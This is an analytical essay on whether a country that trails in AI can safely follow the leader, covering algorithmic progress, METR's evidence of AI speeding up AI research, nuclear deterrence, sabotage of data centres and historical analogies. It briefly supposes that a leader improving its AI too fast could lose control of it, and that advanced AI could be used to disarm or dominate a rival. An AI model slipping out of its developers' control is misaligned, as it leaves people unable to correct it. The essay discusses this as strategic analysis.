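Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

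China has enough computing power for a training run of that size, provided that its developers know how to train models like these. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, the site could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. If software problems cut that to 20%, it would need about 72 days.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given level of ability needs only a sixth as much computing power a year later. A follower with a ninth of the leader's computing power and access to the same methods could then match the leader's present level in about 15 months. The measured lag is about half that. Distillation and Chinese efficiency may explain some of the difference. The leader also doesn't put all its computing power into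 training one model, because several competing American companies share it and all of them use some of it to serve customers.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding a better algorithm takes many experiments. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in one year. With so much more to spend on experiments, the leader should keep finding most of the new methods. If it can keep them secret, the follower has to make the same discoveries with far fewer experiments.

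### Running a model at scale and going beyond it

A follower can match the leader's best model and still lack the computing power to use it as much. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but that the United States would still have far more chips, and better ones. If both countries had the same model and devoted the same share of their computing power to it, the United States could run nine copies for every Chinese one, at Parrack's ratio. Parrack argues that this difference will matter more as AI improves, because countries will then be able to use computing power to run AI researchers, who speed up AI development, and AI workers for the economy and the armed forces.

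A follower can make up some of the difference with smaller models. If a distilled model did a job almost as well with a third of the computing power, the ratio for that job would fall from 9:1 to 3:1. This would help a lot in factories and offices, where most tasks do not need the best model. It would help less in AI research, where a weaker model might fail at the hardest problems however many copies were running.

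To overtake the leader, a follower needs abilities that it can't get by copying. A student model that only imitates its teacher's answers will tend to level off near the teacher's ability, and the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A follower that relied on copying would also slow down if the leader did. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models it could distil would be less capable and there would be less to steal. Chinese developers are less dependent on copying, because they can train large models, improve them after release and make good use of scarce chips. But to move ahead, they would have to find new methods themselves while competing with laboratories that can run many more experiments.

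## Whether a lead could become decisive before a follower catches up

A follower that stays a few months behind the leader may still be safe. That depends on how far ahead the leader could get, and on whether a state that was far ahead could use its AI to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. A leader might get ten years ahead in software and still have to fear its rival's missiles.

### How AI research could speed itself up

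AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. As they take over more of this work, each new model should arrive sooner and be able to take over more still. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this feedback loop into three stages:

1. A more capable model does more research work, or does it better.
2. The extra labour adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
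3. The extra effort produces a more capable model.

The loop keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. It might not, because discoveries usually get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Suppose the leader's first improvement takes 10 weeks, and a follower starts the same process 26 weeks later and copies nothing. The gap between them depends on whether later improvements take more or less time than earlier ones.

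| How long each improvement takes | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | After the leader's 10th improvement | After the leader's 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 2.9 improvements | 5.3 | 10.9 |
| 10% more than the one before | 2.4 improvements | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The follower stays six months behind in both rows, but it ends up far weaker than the leader in the first row and almost as strong in the second.

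The best evidence about the real loop, also called recursive self-improvement (RSI), comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It also concluded that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

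Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks a follower could use such details. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much clearer in Anthropic's unreleased models than in its public ones, so a follower watching only released products could miss it.

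Davidson takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that the resulting feedback loop will keep accelerating progress. More capable models have clearly added a lot of research labour. It is less clear that more labour can sustain that acceleration without faster growth in the supply of chips.

### What would slow the loop down

Experiments take computing power, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the results. If a project took six weeks of thinking and programming and four weeks of experiments, an AI that did the first part instantly would make the project 2.5 times as fast. Any further speedup would require quicker experiments or fewer of them.

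Some economists expected a shortage of computing power to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Davidson thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic rules this out, but that the shortage could still start to matter later. Some new algorithms might also work only in very large training runs, so a company would have to wait for more chips to use them.

AI may also lack judgement about what to try. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. If people still have to choose the experiments, the loop can run only as fast as they choose them.

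Physical production is slower still. Rendall and colleagues describe three things AI could improve: its own software, the quality of chips, and the capacity to make them. A company can install better software overnight, but a better chip has to be made in a factory, and more chips may require a new factory. A sudden jump in the leader's AI would therefore probably begin with better software running on chips the leader already had.

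Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop doesn't run away. At 2.5 times, a follower that automated its research six months after the leader would end up 15 months behind, measured at the old pace of progress, and the gap would then stop growing. A follower could probably tolerate that gap, but in a runaway loop the gap might keep growing until physical constraints stopped it.

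### Six months behind at two different speeds

METR also measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) noted in January that, in the original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

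The faster pace changes what a given lag means. If both countries' models improve at the same rate, the ratio between their time horizons is

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every seven months, a leader can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a follower six months behind can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio is about 3.2. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. A follower six months behind those models would manage about 15 hours at the older, seven-month pace, but only eight and a half at the newer, 3.6-month pace. To keep the ratio at 1.8 at the newer pace, the follower would have had to cut its lag to about three months.

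A follower might not be able to make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. A long task is one in which each step depends on the last, such as finding a bug in a complex program.

Time horizons leave out a lot, however. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human completion times are closer to those of a new employee than those of someone who knows the project well. METR also warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do every job, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

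Work inside AI companies is messier than the tasks METR tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how they use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A leader far ahead in those fields might have a smaller lead in running a factory or planning a campaign.

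The ratio of 3.2 does not mean that the leader's AI is 3.2 times as capable, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures differences in capability between AIs the way a thermometer measures differences in temperature.

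The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the follower's disadvantage between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. So the gap in this one measure has almost certainly widened even if the follower's lag in time stayed constant, but nobody knows how much military or economic power the difference would bring.

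### Why the lead might stay small

*Against racing to AGI* gives two main reasons to doubt that anyone will get far ahead. The first is diminishing returns. If each gain takes much more data and computing power than the last, the leader has to spend heavily for a small advance, while the follower can still advance cheaply. But returns from better algorithms may not diminish in the same way. The paper accepts that a large lead could open up quickly if each new system found better algorithms for the next, unless those gains shrank too.

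The second reason is theft. The paper cites a five-level security scale, on which only the top level protects a company against a state that makes the theft a priority. According to the paper, the leading AI companies were at level two or three in 2025 and could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes.

Theft can keep a follower only a few months behind the leader, but the gap in ability over those months widens if progress speeds up. Suppose a follower needs two months to steal each new model and get it running. At the present doubling time, the leader's time horizon would by then be about 1.5 times as long as the stolen model's. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same two-month delay would make it four times as long. Theft is therefore a weaker defence against a runaway loop, when the follower would need it most, than against a leader that advances steadily.

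The paper, like Delaney, argues that a small lead is unlikely to bring dominance. Dominance may require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15, while a rival at level 29 might be able to defend itself against a leader at level 30.

Even a runaway loop of AI improvement might not help the leader, because the leader has to stay in control of the AI to gain an advantage from it. The faster and less cautiously a state improves its AI, the more likely it is to lose control. This risk makes lasting rule by the leader less likely, but it doesn't make the follower any safer.

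### Whether better AI could defeat nuclear weapons

A state far ahead in AI might grow richer than its rivals and win most conventional battles. To dominate a nuclear power, it would also have to stop that power from destroying its cities. Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, sees two ways it could try to do this: destroying the follower's weapons before launch, or building a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely to work, even for a superintelligent AI.

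A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If the strike took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, they would all succeed only about 37% of the time. Backup systems would improve the odds, but Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate those odds. Even a small failure would be disastrous, because if the follower had 300 warheads, a strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave three.

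Fearon expects the effects of a cyberattack on the follower's command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the follower's weapons or overthrow its government before it recovered. The follower can also disconnect important systems from outside networks and protect its launch orders with printed tables of random codes.

A perfect defence looks even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm the sensors tracking them. States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and a frightened state might smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. It could also hide weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently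 in part because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon therefore thinks that a follower could often restore its deterrent even without advanced AI of its own. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. A government defending its independence would probably care more than one trying to extend its power.

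In forthcoming work, Coates similarly finds that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to bring a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest draw on that work for their own doubts and for their definition of such an advantage.

*Against racing to AGI* also cites Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. On this view, power depends mostly on having large numbers of important weapons, and robots may not improve fast enough for the leader to build those weapons quickly.

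### The case for means that nobody has foreseen

Fearon complains that some debates about superintelligence resemble Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. Whenever someone suggests a countermeasure, someone else imagines an AI that defeats it. Fearon admits that there might be no good response if AI could brainwash any official it chose, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems in that case.

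Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People before modern medicine could not have described a virus, but viruses still killed them. We may be no more able to see how superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas are to see how humans could defeat them.

The reply shows that a list of known methods can't prove the follower safe, but not that an unknown method exists or that the leader would find one before the follower caught up. Unlike gorillas, which had no way to destroy human cities if they felt threatened, the follower already has weapons that work by well-understood physics. The leader would have to be confident of disabling nearly all of them.

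A more serious problem for Fearon's argument is that many of his countermeasures take time to build. If AI let the leader develop new ways to track submarines within months, the follower might not have its decoys and hidden weapons ready in time. Fearon expects the need for factories and training to slow the leader too, but he acknowledges that speed could matter in conventional war. A state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's communications might gain a great short-term advantage.

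The leader might also try to dominate its rival without fighting. Patell and Guest mention unusually effective influence operations, which might change a government's policy without disabling its missiles. Fearon calls it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. That could still weaken a follower badly without making it obey the leader.

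Fearon's case is convincing for a lead of a year or two, when both sides would use technologies that experts can roughly foresee. It gets weaker as the gap widens, because the follower would have to prepare for inventions that its own scientists might not understand. A follower that stays close to the leader therefore also protects its nuclear deterrent.

### What governments believe

A following country's government will have to choose before it knows who is right. Mueller's point that beliefs matter more to deterrence than facts applies especially here, because nobody has seen a superintelligence and much of the evidence is secret. Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring: irresistible attacks, impenetrable defences, explosive economic growth, and control over what people abroad believe. A government might act on fear of any one of these,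 even if Fearon is right.

Rendall and colleagues think the opposite mistake is likely now, because policymakers with no experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction. This disbelief makes an attack less likely, but it could also lead a follower to keep copying for too long.

Kreps argues in the same volume that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous time, because states don't know what their rivals can do or intend. A faster and more open race might be safer if it gave everyone the same expectations. But openness would not reassure a follower that learned the leader's research had begun to accelerate too fast for it to catch up.

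### When following is safe and when it is reckless

| | Even a large lead can't defeat the follower's deterrent | A large lead could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **The lead stays small** | Following is safe | Following is safe while the follower keeps up |
| **The lead grows large** | Following is costly but the state survives | Following is reckless, unless the leader uses its advantage slowly |

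A follower needs only one of these answers to be favourable. If theft and diminishing returns keep the gap narrow, what a much larger lead could do hardly matters. If nuclear deterrence holds, the follower can fall far behind, lose markets and influence, and still keep its independence. Following is reckless only if the feedback loop of AI improving AI keeps accelerating, the follower can't join it in time, and the resulting AI can overcome nuclear weapons or take control some other way.

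The leader still has to turn its inventions into working weapons and defences. If that takes five years and the follower needs two to obtain the same technology, the follower has three years left to protect its deterrent. If automated factories cut the five years to one, the leader's weapons and defences will be ready a year before the follower has the technology.

A follower can also make waiting safer without attacking anyone. Hiding more missiles, building decoys and isolating command systems would make it harder for the leader to exploit a large lead. Fearon recommends such measures to states that worry about a first strike, although he warns that the resulting arms race could be dangerous and expensive. These measures could give more time to a follower that was unsure how far ahead the leader would get, but they would not protect a government against subversion or against AI that nobody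 controlled.

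## Whether an attack would succeed, and what states did in earlier races

Even if a government thinks it reckless to follow the leader, attacking helps only if it delays the leader long enough for the government to catch up or negotiate. Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones, so a delay of about six months might close the gap, provided the United States did not do as much damage in return.

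### What an attack could destroy

In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. These were apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The strikes forced the sites offline and disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran hit the Bahrain site because of its supposed role in American military and intelligence work. It is not known whether the strikes interrupted any of that work.

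Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. It advised customers to move their work to other regions and restore lost data from remote backups. So a much weaker state could put expensive facilities out of action for months, but customers with backups could carry on elsewhere. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it did not have to worry about starting one. A follower that wanted to stop American AI would have to reach sites across North America in peacetime.

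Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is highly vulnerable for now. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

Attacking the chip supply would hurt the follower too, because the factories that supply American companies also make the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers smuggle or rent. The leader would keep the chips it had already installed.

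Destroying data centres has a more immediate effect, but a growing industry can replace them. Suppose the leader's computing capacity doubles every year and the attack doesn't slow construction. Destroying 10% of the capacity would set the leader back by about two months. A six-month delay would require destroying about 29%, and a one-year delay would require destroying half. As noted earlier, Mazarr doubts that either superpower could do damage on that scale without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack could cause a longer delay if the leader had concentrated its most advanced work in one or two places.

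The models would probably survive an attack. A company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, and its researchers would still know how they trained it. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can rebuild data centres, move training to other sites or spread it across many of them. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also doubts that sabotage could deny a determined rival its progress. Covert sabotage might delay the leader longer per attack, since a company can't repair a fault it hasn't noticed, but the sabotage would have to stay hidden for months.

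An attack could therefore plausibly delay the leader but is unlikely to stop it for good. A follower that needed only a few months to catch up might find a delay worth the risk. One years behind would have to attack repeatedly, and the leader would be expecting the later attacks.

### Seeing what the leader is doing

The follower also has to know when to attack. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons why it might not:

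- Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, which they can't see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for this reason.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and leaders can decide what to do.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on frontier AI at once.
- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal from it, so it can raise tensions by itself.

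Because of these problems, a government might sabotage a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss the project that mattered. The leader could also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced than it was. But Arnold thinks China, the follower, probably finds it easier to watch American laboratories than the United States does to watch Chinese ones, because American security is lax and Chinese society is closed.

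Even good spies would raise many false alarms if the danger were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leader has begun a runaway programme, and that spies raise the alarm 90% of the time if it has and 10% of the time if it hasn't. An alarm would then have only about a 32% chance of being right. That probability is too low to justify even covert sabotage in the threshold model described earlier. A second, independent alarm would raise it to about 81%, but the follower might not have time to wait for one.

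Defenders of MAIM (deterrence by threats of sabotage) think the most important signal, fully automated AI research, would be easy to detect. In a reply posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender argues that rivals could detect it in time to disrupt it. A spy inside the company might well notice such research, but satellite images probably wouldn't reveal it.

### Red lines and attribution

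Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the launch of a weapon, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no equivalent. If the leader advances in small steps, the follower may decide that no single step is worth a war until it is too late. Most people also regard training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, so an attacker would have trouble justifying the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that norm to change as governments grasp the danger. They draw a comparison with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

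The two sides also disagree about whether it matters who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney see a weakness in MAIM because sabotage is hard to trace and therefore hard to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on punishment, because a leader that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, whoever might be responsible.

That works if the leader already expects sabotage, but it fits badly with another part of their argument, in which the follower uses early, mild sabotage to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. The leader can't heed that warning unless it knows a rival caused the damage. If a training run fails and nobody knows why, the company may blame its own engineers and start again. The leader might also blame the wrong country. The follower can't easily stay hidden to avoid retaliation and also make its demands clear.

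Theft avoids some of these difficulties. According to the reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article, stealing a model's weights is arguably a kind of MAIM attack, because it also narrows the gap between the two countries. A follower that fears the size of the lead could therefore steal the weights, which destroys nothing and is less likely than sabotage to provoke a war.

### How the Soviet Union got the bomb

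The Soviet Union trailed the United States in nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it caught up through espionage and its own research. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. That August the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how its scientists had produced the material for the bombs. Soviet physicists had ideas for a better design, but their leaders wanted a copy of the American bomb first because they knew it worked. The Soviet Union tested the copy on 29 August 1949 and a lighter, more powerful bomb of its own design in 1951.

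The Soviet Union had stolen plans for the atomic bomb, but it still had to find and mine uranium, build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and check by experiment that the spies' information was right. Estimates of how much time the spying saved usually range from one to two years. A follower in AI faces a similar limit, since it can steal methods and models but still needs chips.

American intelligence underestimated how close the Soviet Union was to an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet atomic test would most probably come in mid-1953.

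This is the best historical example of a great power choosing to copy a dangerous rival, but Stalin had little choice. Soviet bombers could not have stopped American bomb production, so his restraint does not show that he would have rejected an attack that could have worked. Waiting was also an acceptable risk, because the United States had only a few dozen bombs as late as 1948 and the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe in the meantime.

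### When Washington considered attacking

Some Americans wanted to fight before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. In a speech in August 1950, the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

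NSC-68, a secret government review of national strategy, had already rejected the idea in April. It said that atomic strikes alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The United States had a much larger arsenal and good reason to fear what was coming, yet it chose to live with a nuclear-armed rival.

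The United States made the same choice about China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered stopping China from building a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

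China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected the test to come after the end of the year and to use plutonium, but China used enriched uranium. A strike on the places where analysts thought China was making plutonium could have started a war without hitting the uranium for the first bomb.

### Iraq and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq never replaced the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme, which Iraq had not had before. The programme used a slower and more difficult method, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

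Iraq managed to hide most of its nuclear sites. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than twenty. An attack on an AI leader could similarly push its most advanced work into hidden or military sites, where a follower would find it harder to monitor and copy.

Iran has faced almost every means of attack short of nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, apparently wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Shootings and bombings killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists. Iran kept enriching uranium, and after an explosion at its Natanz plant in April 2021, it began enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade.

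In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). But Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to them, and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also don't know exactly where another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is. Iran told the agency about that plant on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

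The dispute over Iran's nuclear program continued after the bombing. A new war broke out on 28 February 2026, and further attacks hit nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reports that the United States struck Iran again in November while President Trump claimed progress in talks. By December Trump was casting doubt on the talks, according to a headline from the Arms Control Association.

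Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran as an analogy for MAIM. The case shows that states will use both sabotage and bombs against a programme they fear, and that doing so can delay it. But the attackers still lost track of the material that worried them most, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons and they could bomb it almost at will. Model weights would be even harder to account for because, unlike uranium, they can be copied.

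### Stronger states attacking weaker ones

In all these cases except the Soviet one, the state that attacked or considered attacking was stronger than its target, already had nuclear weapons, and wanted to stop a newcomer from getting them. In AI, a follower would be attacking the state ahead of it, which would be harder because the leader can probably retaliate with greater force and may have better cyber defences. The follower also wants the technology the leader produces, whereas Israel had nothing to learn from Iraq's reactor.

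If powerful states only delayed the nuclear programs of Iraq and Iran, a follower should expect no more from attacking the United States. But it might be more desperate. The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb in 1964 because its own arsenal was far larger, while a follower that expected the leader to gain lasting dominance would have no similar reassurance. The nuclear cases are therefore better evidence of how well attacks work than of how a frightened follower would behave.

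### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is a closer match. Japan was much weaker, producing less than a tenth as much steel, and it was falling further behind. In July 1940 Congress had approved an enormous expansion of the US Navy. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would be about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941, but only about 30% by 1944.

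Japan also depended on its rival for supplies. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off the trade in the summer of 1941 after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's reserves would last two years at most. Its leaders could withdraw from territory they had conquered, as Washington demanded, or fight while they still had fuel and a strong fleet. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he had no confidence in a war that lasted into a second or third year. The government hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify its gains and negotiate before American production decided the war.

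Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged eight battleships, but the United States returned six of them to service. The attack could not reach the American shipyards and factories that were making Japan's position worse every year. A follower that destroyed some data centres but left the leader able to build more would make much the same mistake.

Japan's decision fits the argument that a state may attack when its prospects are getting worse and its rival has cut off what it needs. It also shows that a weaker country may start a war it expects to lose if the fighting drags on. But Japan was already fighting to conquer China, and it could have kept its independence by giving up that war. It also didn't face a nuclear-armed opponent. A follower in AI could hope to avoid defeat by keeping its own nuclear deterrent, which Japan didn't have.

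### What war games add

Nobody has faced this decision in AI, so researchers have studied it through role-play. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players whose governments seem to be falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers have become more concerned about this. Disruptions to the chip supply in the game slow AI down but don't stop it.

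RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises ask players to act as senior officials advising the American president. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says that it has reached AGI first and asks the government for help. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

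In another scenario, players had to respond to an apparent robot insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that a key need was to work out who or what was responsible. A government whose data centres had begun to fail would face the same problem.

These games are weak evidence of what a real follower would do. Girven, who works on the RAND exercises, describes 52 two-hour sessions with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. Two Moonshots casts the players as the leader's government, with the follower as the threat, so it provides no direct evidence of whether Beijing would attack. The designers choose the crisis and the information players receive, and players don't put their careers or a city at risk by recommending force. RAND did not randomly assign players' beliefs, so people who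 were already hawkish may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

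## What China and other lagging states say and do

China is the nearest follower, and its plans and its companies' conduct are more direct evidence of what it wants than war games are. It only partly fits the label "fast follower". Many Chinese developers copy American models, but the government set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI, and some of the country's best-known developers want to do more than follow.

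### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI plan whose opening lines called for building a "first-mover advantage". China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Copying might be enough to reach the first goal, but not the last. The planners also expected most of the money to come from using AI. They wanted the AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries ten times as much.

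Later policies put adoption first. The State Council's AI Plus initiative, launched in August 2025, sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is much vaguer than the adoption targets.

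The Chinese term for AGI also causes confusion, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A Chinese official who supports developing it may only want software that many industries can use. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

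The article argues that American technology companies have exaggerated the race, so it stresses evidence that China is calm about it. It also shows that China's priorities depend partly on its circumstances. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry, plenty of industrial data and many mid-level engineers. Putting everything into huge models would make little sense for companies short of chips and capital. If chips became plentiful, the government might pursue frontier AI harder. It has never withdrawn its goal of leading by 2030.

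### Developers who want to lead

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rejected the role of follower in July 2024, before most people outside China had heard of the company. Liang told the Chinese technology publication Waves that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than a year or two of progress, and that China would always be a follower unless that changed. The leaders of Alibaba and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI, though with much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

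Copying also goes in more than one direction, since a company may lead in one technique and follow in another. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it. Arbel and Tokson argue that OpenAI's first reasoning model moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate as well as follow.

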